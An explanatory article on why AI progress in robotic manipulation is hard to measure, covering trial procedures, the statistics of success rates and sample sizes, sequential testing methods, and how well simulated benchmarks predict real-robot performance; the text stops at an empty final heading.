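# Measuring AI progress in robotics and the physical world: why it is poorly tracked and how a rapid advance could be detected

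## What measuring a robot's ability involves

Measuring AI progress in robotics means finding out which physical tasks a machine can do without human help, how reliably it does them, and how quickly that is changing. Traditional robots run a fixed program for a fixed task, so their engineers can predict fairly well what they will do. Newer robots learn from examples and attempt tasks in changing surroundings. Nobody can tell from such a robot's design what it can do, so someone has to test it. Self-driving cars already carry large numbers of paying passengers. The more open questions concern manipulation, which means moving or changing objects by contact.

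According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), most of what people need help with happens in physical spaces. AI that works only on a screen can therefore raise output in only part of the economy, and growth forecasts depend on when AI can do physical work too. This also matters for risk, because an AI system without capable robots needs people to build, carry and repair things for it. A government that follows only software tests could miss the point when AI no longer needs that help.

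### One trial, from set-up to reset

Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug on a coaster. One attempt is called a trial or, in the field's jargon, a rollout. It starts with an observation, which consists of camera images of the table, readings of the arm's position from sensors in its joints, and an instruction typed by a person.

A robot's policy is the program, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns observations into the robot's next movements. A policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Usage varies, and *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026* (Reuss, 2025) reserves the term for models that were first trained on pictures and text from the internet.

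The arm then moves in short bursts. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes a system tested at Toyota Research Institute whose policy runs at ten steps a second. The policy predicts the next 16 steps, the robot carries out the first 8, and the policy predicts again from new images.

A small error matters little while the gripper moves through empty air, but a gripper that closes slightly off the handle may tip the mug over. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered hands, explains why contact is different. A finger can push on an object but cannot pull it, and each touch or release changes which equations of motion describe the robot and the object.

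Somebody then has to decide whether the robot succeeded, and observers can disagree. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot got the ice in, hesitated for a few seconds, then put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of the three called the trial a failure and the third called it a success. They advise writing down the success criterion beforehand and having someone other than the person who wrote it do the judging. Evaluators also need rules for when a trial ends. In *ReTouch* (2026), a study of touch sensing in manipulation, most tasks have a limit of 60 seconds, the robot may try again within that time if nobody helps it, and an emergency stop ends the attempt.

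Each trial can be scored as a success or failure, which yields a success rate over many trials, or given a progress score, which credits the steps completed. The two measures can give very different results. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested one policy that finished a pancake-serving task in only 4 of 23 trials, yet picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. It had trouble lifting the pancake afterwards.

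The last step is the reset, in which a person puts the mug back, moves the coaster to its next starting position and clears up whatever fell. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) notes that in earlier real-robot benchmarks a person still prepares the scene before every rollout; some newer systems automate this, though usually only for tasks fixed in advance by their designers. The reset is never exact. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, lists object placement, lighting and hardware wear as small differences that can change a task's difficulty considerably. In the study by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but in 0 of 8 after the lab was reorganised, even though the shirt started in the same positions. To match object placement, the Toyota evaluators lay a faint image of the intended scene over the live camera picture and shift the objects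 until the two match. They do this without knowing which policy they are about to run.

The meaning of a score also depends on the policy's training data. Most training data for manipulation come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the images and movements. The Toyota team trained on roughly 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks of its own. Developers often follow such broad training with fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of one task or one robot. This can help a great deal. On setting a breakfast table, the Toyota team's general policy, fine-tuned on 15% of the available demonstrations, beat a policy trained from scratch on all of them. But a score measured after fine-tuning is little evidence of how the general policy would do on a task that wasn't in its training data.

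Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks absent from the training data, and measuring it requires separate trials. *EgoWAM* (2026) includes a task similar to the mug task, in which a robot must set a cup upright on a saucer. It tests each method in 20 trials with familiar objects in a familiar scene, and in 20 more where either the objects or the scene is new.

A mug-and-coaster score depends on the robot's body as well as its policy. Researchers call a particular body, with its joints, gripper, sensors and cameras, an embodiment. According to the essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, hardware details such as sensor placement, motor type and heat build-up often affect the outcome more than the algorithm does.

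### The contrast with language models

A typical benchmark for a language model is a file of questions with an answer key or a grading program. Anyone with access can run the same questions on this week's model and last year's, often within hours, with nothing to reset afterwards. Tracking trends therefore takes little extra work. Stanford HAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. These tests have faults, but the faults are in the same file used to test every model. The same Stanford HAI publication cites a review that found invalid questions in nine popular benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%.

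The parts of a robot benchmark include task specifications, environments, robot data, demonstrations, metrics and evaluation scripts, according to Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*. To repeat a physical test, a second laboratory also needs the robot, objects such as the table and mug, and a person to reset them.

### Why recorded demonstrations cannot replace trials

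A quicker substitute for physical trials is a fixed test set of recorded demonstrations. Researchers record a person steering the arm through the task, show the policy each recorded moment, and measure how far its proposed action is from the person's. The test takes minutes of computing, and nobody has to reset the scene.

A robot's actions change what it sees next, whereas a language model's wrong answer to one test question doesn't change the next question. If the arm drifts a centimetre to the left, the next camera image shows the gripper a centimetre to the left, perhaps a view that no demonstration contains. The policy is less reliable on unfamiliar views, so its next error is likely to be larger and to lead to an even less familiar view. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses the usual name for this, compounding errors. The standard remedy in training also requires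 running the robot. Developers let the policy act, ask an expert for the right action in each situation it reached, and add those answers to the training data.

Even a low error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. A policy that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calculates. This assumes that the 99% holds throughout, but errors compound because the rate falls once the robot has strayed. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some ordinary-looking control problems and ways of scoring the outcome, the running policy's error exceeds its error on the expert's recorded states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is a worst-case theorem, and real policies often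 do better because they recover, for example by backing off and trying again when the gripper misses. Recorded data cannot measure recovery, since the policy's mistakes have no consequences there.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested whether a policy's error on recorded demonstrations predicts its success on a real robot. Four kinds of policy learned to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. Cowling scored 82 saved versions on 25 demonstrations kept out of training, then compared the scores with the results of 930 real trials. Among the policies with the most training data, the ranking was nearly reversed, with lower offline error going with worse results on the robot. The policy with the lowest error of all succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of its trials the arm never left its resting position.

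No set of demonstrations can include a policy's failure to move, because the demonstrator always started moving. This problem is separate from compounding errors and is not limited to low-cost arms. The Toyota team saw a policy sit still in 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down. Cutting the idle seconds from the start of the demonstrations raised Cowling's policy from 2 successes in 40 trials to 34 in 70, an improvement the offline scores did not predict.

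Some of the reversal is an artefact, since Cowling measured the errors of different policies over different numbers of steps. But the only two policies measured over the same number of steps had almost the same offline error, and one succeeded in 38% of trials while the other succeeded in 73%. These results come from one task on one robot arm, and the exact figures will not carry over to other robots. For one of those two policies, the offline scores did predict success well among the trials in which the arm started moving.

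Offline scores can be improved by counting only the errors that matter most. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts errors only during the moments that decide the outcome, such as the grasp, and ignores long movements through the air where many different paths would work. Across 27 policies in simulation, this improved the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be perfect. The score can help a developer choose which version to try next. Huang and colleagues do not claim that it can replace trials, and the way errors compound suggests that it can't.

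### What a monitor needs from an instrument

A monitor, such as a government office that wants to know whether robots are suddenly getting better, needs the same test repeated over time, a common scale for the results, coverage of the strongest systems, and a known margin of error. A field that lacks one or more of these is under-instrumented, even if it has many benchmarks. Robotics has plenty, along with shared sets of test objects, but *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem* points out that a set of objects anyone can download is not an agreed method of testing.

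Repetition is among the rarest of the four. Most robot benchmarks are published once, in a paper that reports results only for the policies chosen at the time. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* gives the example of PolaRiS, a benchmark whose results track real-world performance well. Its creators do not update the results, so they cover only the policies included in the original paper. They show ability at one date, and monitoring progress requires results from at least two.

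Robotics studies have no common scale for scoring success. If a robot is supposed to hang a mug on a hook but drops it after grasping and lifting it, it earns 50% under the scoring rules in *MAESTRO* (2025) and one point of three, or 33%, under those in *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026). Neither rule is wrong, but plotting the two results on one chart would show a change where none had happened. Labels don't help much, since the "Success Rate" in the main results of *ReTouch* is an average of partial scores for all but one of its tasks. Among the 113 methods that Abuelsamen surveyed, 98 had a stated criterion for success, and no two criteria were the same. Another survey, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), compares results only within each study for similar reasons.

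Coverage fails when the best systems are not tested. In October 2025, openly available models were beating well-known company models on the popular simulated benchmarks, so anyone relying on those scores would have concluded that the companies had no lead. But Reuss had just watched Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics attempt a wide range of new tasks at a conference, with arbitrary objects and reworded instructions. Reuss's own model held the top scores on one of the simulated benchmarks but, by Reuss's account, came nowhere close to Gemini Robotics' performance. According to the essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, the major companies have too much to lose and too little to gain from public competition.

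Papers often omit the margin of error because they omit the number of trials needed to calculate it. Of the 89 papers in Abuelsamen's survey that report experiments on a real robot, 19 don't state how many times the robot ran. Nine successes in ten trials and ninety in a hundred are both reported as 90%, so a reader who has only the percentage cannot tell whether the robot is reliable or was lucky.

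## How many physical trials a reliable result needs

A robot that puts a mug on a coaster in 7 of 10 trials has an observed success rate of 70%. Its true success rate is the share of trials it would complete if it repeated the task endlessly under the same range of conditions. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of that rate. A robot with a true rate of 50% would get seven or more successes in about one in six sets of ten trials, and a robot with a true rate of 85% would get seven or fewer about as often.

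Statisticians treat such trials like flips of a biased coin. Every trial has the same probability of success, p, and no trial affects another. Over n trials the observed rate, written p̂, scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of the time it lands within 1.96 standard deviations of p. A confidence interval turns this reasoning around and collects every value of p that would put the observed result inside that range. Solving for p gives the Wilson interval, whose two ends are

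[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For 7 successes in 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 39.7% to 89.2%, so the robot may fail more often than it succeeds or succeed almost nine times in ten. For 70 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from 60.4% to 78.1%. With ten times as many trials, the interval is still a little over a third as wide, because the width shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. The 95% means that if many evaluators calculated intervals this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

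Measuring a success rate precisely takes the most trials when the robot succeeds about half the time. For that case, Abuelsamen calculates that estimating the rate to within 20 percentage points takes 21 trials, to within 10 points takes 93, and to within 5 points takes 381. In Abuelsamen's survey of work on robot hands, 39 papers give the number of real trials behind each reported rate, and the most common number is 10, less than half of what a 20-point margin requires. More papers have stated their trial counts since 2025, but the typical count has not risen since 2024.

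### Telling two policies apart

Someone monitoring progress mostly needs to compare two policies, or this year's policy with last year's. A comparison takes more trials than a single estimate because chance affects both results.

Suppose two policies have true success rates of 60% and 70%, and each gets n trials. The evaluator first chooses a significance level and a power. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good policies. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference.

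If both policies had a true rate of 65%, the gap between their observed rates would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35/n), or √(0.455/n). To limit false alarms to 5%, the evaluator declares a difference only when the gap exceeds 1.96 times that figure. With true rates of 60% and 70%, the observed gap scatters around 0.10 instead, with a standard deviation of √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)/n), or √(0.45/n). It exceeds the threshold 80% of the time if 0.10 lies 0.84 of these standard deviations above the threshold. The two conditions together give

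0.10 = 1.96√(0.455/n) + 0.84√(0.45/n),

and solving for n gives 356 trials per policy, or 712 in all. At three minutes a trial, including the reset, that is about 36 hours of work to compare two policies on one task. Ten tasks would take one person nearly nine 40-hour weeks.

Three minutes per trial is a reasonable guess for ordinary tabletop tasks. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, needed about one minute per trial for short tasks such as picking up a block. Abuelsamen cites an evaluation across three institutions that took more than 2,500 rollouts and more than 100 hours of human labour, or roughly two and a half minutes per rollout. Neither figure leaves much time for dealing with failed attempts, which may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in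 *Physical AI*.

The same calculation for other pairs of success rates shows that halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Labour for both policies at three minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 | 2 hours |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 9 hours |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 36 hours |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 | 147 hours |

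A monitor who runs 20 trials a year can therefore count on noticing a jump in success rate from 50% to 90%, but will usually miss a rise from 60% to 70%. Small tests can detect very large changes on a task that robots currently do poorly, but they are of little use for measuring a steady trend.

Pairing trials can lower these numbers. The evaluator runs both policies from the same starting arrangement before moving to the next. The comparison then depends only on arrangements where one policy succeeds and the other fails, so those that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. Abuelsamen calculates that if the policies disagree on 30% of arrangements, 57 pairs can distinguish a 50% success rate from a 70% one, compared with 93 unpaired trials per policy. The same formula gives about 230 pairs for distinguishing 60% from 70%. The 30% is an assumption, since the papers in the survey do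 not report how often policies disagree. If pairing doesn't help, the number of trials needed per policy is roughly the same as without it.

Testing more policies raises the chance that at least one scores well by luck. Suppose ten laboratories each build a policy with a true success rate of 60% and each run ten trials. The chance that at least one laboratory observes a success rate of 80% or better is 84%, and that laboratory is the most likely to announce a record. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair among five policies takes ten tests, so each test has to meet a significance level of 0.5% rather than 5%. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one then takes about 600 trials per policy.

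### Two worked cases

A typical small comparison can leave doubt about which policy is better. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies on a pancake task. One succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and the other in 11 of 17 (65%). Their Bayesian analysis started by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, then updated that belief with the trial results. It found an 11% probability that the policy with the lower score was actually better.

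They then repeated the calculation with the same percentages but ten times as many trials (150 of 180 against 110 of 170), which left practically no doubt about which policy was better. By the power calculation above, an evaluator who expects a gap of this size needs about 86 trials per policy.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a Toyota Research Institute study, is one of the few to work at such a scale, with 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots, and usually 200 times in simulation. In each bundle of real trials, every policy ran once from the same starting arrangement, in random order, so that a change in the afternoon light would affect all the policies about equally.

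Even this effort left wide margins of error. The Toyota team notes that with 50 rollouts, a 95% interval is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, so only the largest effects can be measured reliably. The team warns that "many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". It did not rerun other groups' experiments to see how many results would fail to replicate, but the arithmetic supports the warning, since most papers run far fewer than 50 trials and many report differences of 10 or 20 points.

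The study mainly compared broadly trained policies, fine-tuned for each task, with policies trained from scratch on that task alone. On five difficult real-world tasks that were new to the broadly trained policy, the success rates differed enough to distinguish the two approaches on only two. When the team pooled the results across tasks, the fine-tuned policies did better. Pooling is often the only practical way to reach a firm conclusion, but it can show that one method is better on average without showing which tasks it improves.

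The Toyota team also puts little weight on the absolute success rates. It chose tasks hard enough for policies to succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are hard to detect when success rates are near 0% or 100%. Researchers can also raise or lower the rate by narrowing or widening the range of starting positions. A 50% success rate in this study is therefore weak evidence of how useful the robot would be in a kitchen.

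### Showing that a robot is reliable

Someone deciding whether a robot can work unattended has a different question, namely how rarely it fails. A perfect record in a short test answers this badly. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 of 20 trials. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is the success rate at which 20 straight successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving p²⁰ = 0.025 gives 83.2%. So the perfect record is compatible with a robot that fails about one time in six. (This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval; the Wilson formula gives 83.9%.)

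A robot that makes a thousand grasps a day and fails in 0.1% of them will fail about once a day. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs enough trials that a robot with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing them all without failing. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives 2,995, so the robot must complete about 3,000 trials without a failure. At three minutes per trial, testing one policy on one task takes 150 hours.

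The robot also has to be considerably better than the standard to have a fair chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the evaluator needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same conclusion. Laboratory tests of the usual size can distinguish robots that mostly fail from robots that mostly succeed, but they are too small to distinguish a 95% success rate from a 99.9% one, a difference that may determine whether a robot can work unsupervised.

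### Getting an answer from fewer trials

The sample sizes above apply when the evaluator fixes the number of trials beforehand and analyses the results once. This wastes trials if one policy is far better, since the answer may be obvious halfway through. But stopping early, or adding trials when the result is nearly significant, invalidates an ordinary test because each extra analysis is another chance of a false positive. If two policies perform equally well, an evaluator who runs five equal batches, tests at the 5% level after each and stops at the first significant result will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time.

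Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that lets evaluators check the results repeatedly during an experiment. The evaluator chooses a significance level and a maximum number of trials, then runs the two policies in pairs. After each pair, a rule uses the number of trials and each policy's successes so far to determine whether to declare the new policy better, declare the old one better, or continue. If the two policies are equally good, the rule limits the total chance of a false alarm over the whole sequence, whatever success rate they share. If the evaluator reaches the maximum without enough evidence, the test ends without a verdict.

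STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests, and in one comparison over several tasks it saved more than 160 simulated rollouts. Its advantage was greatest when the policies had similar success rates. Such close comparisons, like 60% against 70%, still take many trials on average, far more than lopsided ones. Related sequential methods can also flag changes in a robot's results over time.

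Scoring each trial on a graded scale instead of pass or fail also reduces the number of trials needed. In another comparison by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot had to put an energy bar on a tray, and two policies succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. The success rates were too close to tell the policies apart, but the policies failed in different ways. When the first policy failed, it had usually missed or dropped the bar. The second picked up the bar in all 20 trials, and when it failed, it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. A score that gives credit for the grasp captures this difference.

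*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, a sequential test for graded scores that works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets part of it on the new policy scoring higher than the old one. After each pair of trials, the stake is multiplied by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is the fraction at risk. With half the stake at risk and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the stake grows by 25%. Fourteen such results in a row would take it past 20.

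If the new policy is no better on average, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the evaluator can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and declare the new policy better at the 5% significance level. The method adjusts the fraction of the stake bet on each trial, using only the results of earlier trials.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues tried N-SCORE on data from more than 4,500 real rollouts and 2,000 simulated ones. At best, it needed 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and 50% fewer than sequential tests of success or failure. Abuelsamen cites an example from this work in which establishing a difference took 80 trials using successes and failures, but only 18 using a continuous score. Similarly, in the Toyota results, success rates separated the methods on two of the five difficult real tasks, while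 the team's progress scores separated them on four.

However, a higher average progress score does not always mean more completed tasks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested π₀.₅, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on simulated tasks of varying difficulty. π₀.₅ completed 29.7% of its attempts at simple tasks and 13.5% at complex ones, yet its average progress score was slightly higher on the complex tasks, 0.44 against 0.39. Long tasks have more steps that can earn partial credit. Graded scores are most useful for detecting early progress on tasks that no robot can yet finish. Once robots often finish a task, anyone tracking useful work has to go back to measuring the success rate and run the extra trials it requires.

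The third approach is to use earlier results to choose the next test condition. Evaluators often pick object positions and camera angles at random, and some of those trials only confirm what earlier ones showed. Liao and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts a policy's score in every possible condition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They then run the next trial in the condition expected to add the most information to the model. They start with 30 randomly chosen trials and update the model after each new one.

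To test whether choosing trials actively helps, researchers first ran a robot arm through 2,331 valid combinations of object position, table height and camera position across three tasks. They then replayed the recorded results as if an evaluator could run only 100 trials per task. Active choice typically matched the best accuracy of random choice with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Random choice was a strong baseline, though, and not every version of the active method beat it.

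The replay used one recorded result for each combination, which assumes that the policy behaves almost identically when it repeats a trial. Liao and colleagues saw such consistency in their own tests, but a less consistent policy would need repeated trials at the same settings. The method saves trials but not necessarily time, because moving a camera and changing the table height between trials can take longer than working through one setting at a time. It maps where one policy succeeds and fails, which helps a developer decide where to collect more demonstrations, but it doesn't compare policies.

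An evaluator cannot multiply these savings together because each is measured against a different baseline: the 32% against older sequential tests, the 70% against tests of fixed length, and the 20 to 40 trials against random choice in a different kind of problem. Graded scores and early stopping will probably cut many comparisons to half their planned length or less when the performance gap is large, but they will help much less when it is small.

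### Errors that remain after the statistics

All the calculations so far rely on trials being independent, but real trials are often correlated. In one shirt-folding experiment, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two policies 25 times each, five times from each of five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials overall, but both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. More repeats from the same five arrangements would reveal little about how either policy would perform from a new one.

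A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per arrangement and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ were 0.5 in the shirt experiment, the 25 trials would count as about eight independent ones for judging performance on new arrangements. Papers rarely provide the information needed for this correction, so even a properly calculated interval may be too narrow.

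Trials from the same week also share a room, a camera mounting and a level of wear on the gripper, all of which can affect the results. Running policies in random order keeps these conditions from biasing a comparison made on one day, but not a comparison with results from two years ago. The effects can be large, as with the shirt-folding policy that stopped succeeding after the lab was reorganised. A monitor can guard against them by keeping an old policy and its robot, and rerunning them alongside the new policy.

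An interval also applies to only one trained version of a policy. The Toyota team notes that its intervals leave out the randomness of training. Training the same design again on the same data would produce a somewhat different policy, perhaps with a different success rate. Measuring this variation would mean training several copies and testing each one, and few laboratories can afford to do that for even a single copy.

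For a claim about new objects, the sample size is the number of objects tested. A robot that picks up one unfamiliar mug 100 times has shown only that it can handle that mug. Abuelsamen calculates that 20 objects with five trials each, 100 trials in total, leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way on the success rate for objects in general. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 93 objects. Half of the surveyed papers that report how many unfamiliar objects they used had ten or fewer, so claims that a policy works on "novel objects" often rest on less evidence than their trial counts suggest.

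Human scoring adds errors that running more trials does not average out. Separate reviewers at Toyota rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-robot trials. They disagreed with the recorded verdict on success in 2.31% of cases, and with the answers to individual scoring questions in 6.25%. This hardly matters when comparing success rates of 50% and 70%. But in a reliability test that allows no failures in 3,000 trials, the same error rate would produce about 69 wrong verdicts. Graded scores reduce the number of trials needed but require more of these human judgements per trial.

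Better statistics reduce the number of resets, and automation can make each reset quicker for some tasks. Abuelsamen cites AutoEval, an automated test station that ran about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions and regular pauses for the robot's motors to cool. At that pace, the 712 trials needed to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one would take about 20 hours of robot time and very little human work. The station takes one to three hours to set up. It records only success or failure, so it cannot use graded scores to reduce the number of trials. It works with a simple gripper, and Abuelsamen expects a tendon-driven hand to need several days for the same number of trials.

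## Simulated tests and how well they predict real performance

A computer can run many simulated trials at once, day and night, and return every object to its exact starting position. The Toyota team's 47,000 simulated rollouts would have taken about a year of round-the-clock work on one real robot, even at ten minutes a trial. But a monitor can use simulated results to judge real robots only if simulated and real performance are correlated. Researchers call the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on a physical robot the sim-to-real gap.

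### What a simulator computes

A simulator advances a virtual scene in small time steps. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a test suite that takes 500 steps per simulated second. In the mug task, each step turns the policy's latest command into forces at the arm's joints, checks which shapes are touching, calculates the forces between them, and moves everything forward by two milliseconds. At longer intervals, the simulator draws what the robot's cameras would see and passes the images to the policy. Because the simulator has the exact position of every object, it can also score the trial and reset the scene without human help.

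The forces between touching objects are hard to simulate accurately. Whether a gripper holds a mug depends on friction, which simulators usually reduce to one number per pair of surfaces, the coefficient μ. A two-fingered gripper that presses with 5 newtons on each side can hold a 300-gram mug only if 2 × μ × 5 is at least the mug's weight, 0.3 × 9.8 newtons, so μ must be at least 0.29. If the true value is 0.35 and the simulator's designer guessed 0.25, the simulated robot drops a mug that the real one can lift. Li and colleagues, for example, estimated friction from the typical properties of each material and looked up densities with a search engine or GPT-4.

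Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers can describe a mug's position and orientation, but a shirt can crumple in countless ways, and each touch changes its shape. RoboLab, the simulated benchmark from Yang and colleagues, therefore uses only rigid objects on a table, excluding cloth, cables and bags. Most of the agreement figures below also come from rigid objects, so they provide little evidence of how well simulation predicts performance on tasks like folding laundry.

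Simulated camera images also differ from real ones in ways that may look trivial to a person. Li and colleagues tested a policy called Octo-Base in simulation. It succeeded in none of its trials with the simulated arm's original colours, and in 29.3% after they adjusted the colours to match the real arm. When they then wrapped a real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the change than another policy.

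Real sensors add noise, and real computers and motors add delay. A simulator includes neither unless its designer adds them, and it can pause while a model decides what to do. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which the simulation paused while the language model GPT-6 Astra took more than 30 seconds over each decision. In the real world, falling objects would have landed in that time.

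### Why walking and navigation transfer better

Developers of self-driving cars routinely test in simulation before going on the road, and simulation has also worked well for training walking robots. A robot that navigates a building mostly avoids touching things, and the building doesn't move, so a good three-dimensional scan captures most of what matters. A walking robot depends on contact mainly between its feet and the ground. Its developers know the shape of the feet and can train the policy under many randomly chosen levels of friction, so the real level probably falls within the range. The robot can usually correct a slightly bad step with the next one.

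In manipulation, the robot handles objects whose weight and friction nobody has measured, and a small slip changes where the object is for the rest of the task. Li and colleagues say manipulation is harder to simulate than navigation because of this tight loop between robot and surroundings. The difference is one of degree, since some manipulation skills learned in simulation work on real robots, and some navigation policies have learned to exploit a simulator's flaws.

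### Two measures of agreement

To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on a real robot. Call policy i's real success rate Rᵢ and its simulated one Sᵢ, with averages R̄ and S̄ over all N policies. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²].

It equals 1 when the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when there is no linear relationship.

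The second measure, the mean maximum rank violation or MMRV, concerns the order of the policies. Li and colleagues proposed it because ordinary rank correlations treat swapping two nearly equal policies as just as serious as swapping a good one and a bad one. For each policy, the evaluator finds all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real gap among them, and averages these gaps:

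MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × 1[(Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ)].

The last factor is 1 if the simulator has the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, so a perfect ranking gives an MMRV of 0.

Three policies, A, B and C, might have real success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and simulated rates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. The numerator of r is then 0.147 and the denominator 0.158, so r is about 0.93. The simulator ranks only A and B in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.1, so the largest violation is 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. The MMRV is the mean of these, about 0.07. Both figures would look good in a paper, but anyone who relied on the simulator would choose B even though A has the higher real success rate.

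Neither measure checks whether the simulated success rates match the real ones in absolute terms. If the simulated rates had been 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, exactly half the real ones, r would be 1 and MMRV would be 0. That is good enough for a developer choosing between policies, and Li and colleagues say they aim only for relative performance, but it often isn't good enough for monitoring progress. With the same halving, someone waiting for robots to complete 90% of a set of household tasks would see a simulated score of only 45% when robots reached that level.

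### From SIMPLER to X2Real

Earlier simulated tests of manipulation evaluated policies in the same virtual world they were trained in. SIMPLER instead uses simulation to test policies trained on real robots. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the two arms followed nearly the same path. Before this adjustment, a replayed demonstration missed the drink can it was meant to pick up. To make the simulated images resemble real ones, they placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects.

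A pasted photograph works only while the camera stays still, and many newer policies use a camera on the robot's wrist. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, solved this by filming the real scene for a few minutes and reconstructing it as a cloud of small coloured discs, which a computer can draw from any angle. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. Simulated scores for the unmodified policies still did not track their real scores well enough to rank them. Jain and colleagues therefore briefly trained every policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations, all from scenes and tasks outside the test, to adapt it to the simulator's appearance.

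The more recent benchmarks cover more tasks. RoboLab has 120, and a language model can propose more scenes, which are added only if they pass a physics check. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones on three kinds of two-armed robot. X2Real, from the Chinese company X Square Robot, has 44 simulated tasks, and its simulated arm stays within millimetres of the real arm's position when both receive the same commands. Other recent collections, such as MolmoSpaces and RoboCasa365, also widen the range of homes, tasks or robots.

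| Benchmark | Real results used for comparison | Policies compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | Three kinds of task on one robot | 6 | Average r 0.92, MMRV 0.06 |
| PolaRiS | Six scenes, 20 trials per policy in each | 5 | Average r 0.90, lowest 0.81 |
| RoboLab | Ratings from RoboArena, a shared test on real robots | 4 | r 0.68, identical ranking |
| X2Real | Eight tasks | 1 | r 0.74 for success rates, 0.84 for progress scores |
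| RoboDojo | None, because its real tasks do not match its simulated ones | None | Not measured |

### How much weight the agreement figures can bear

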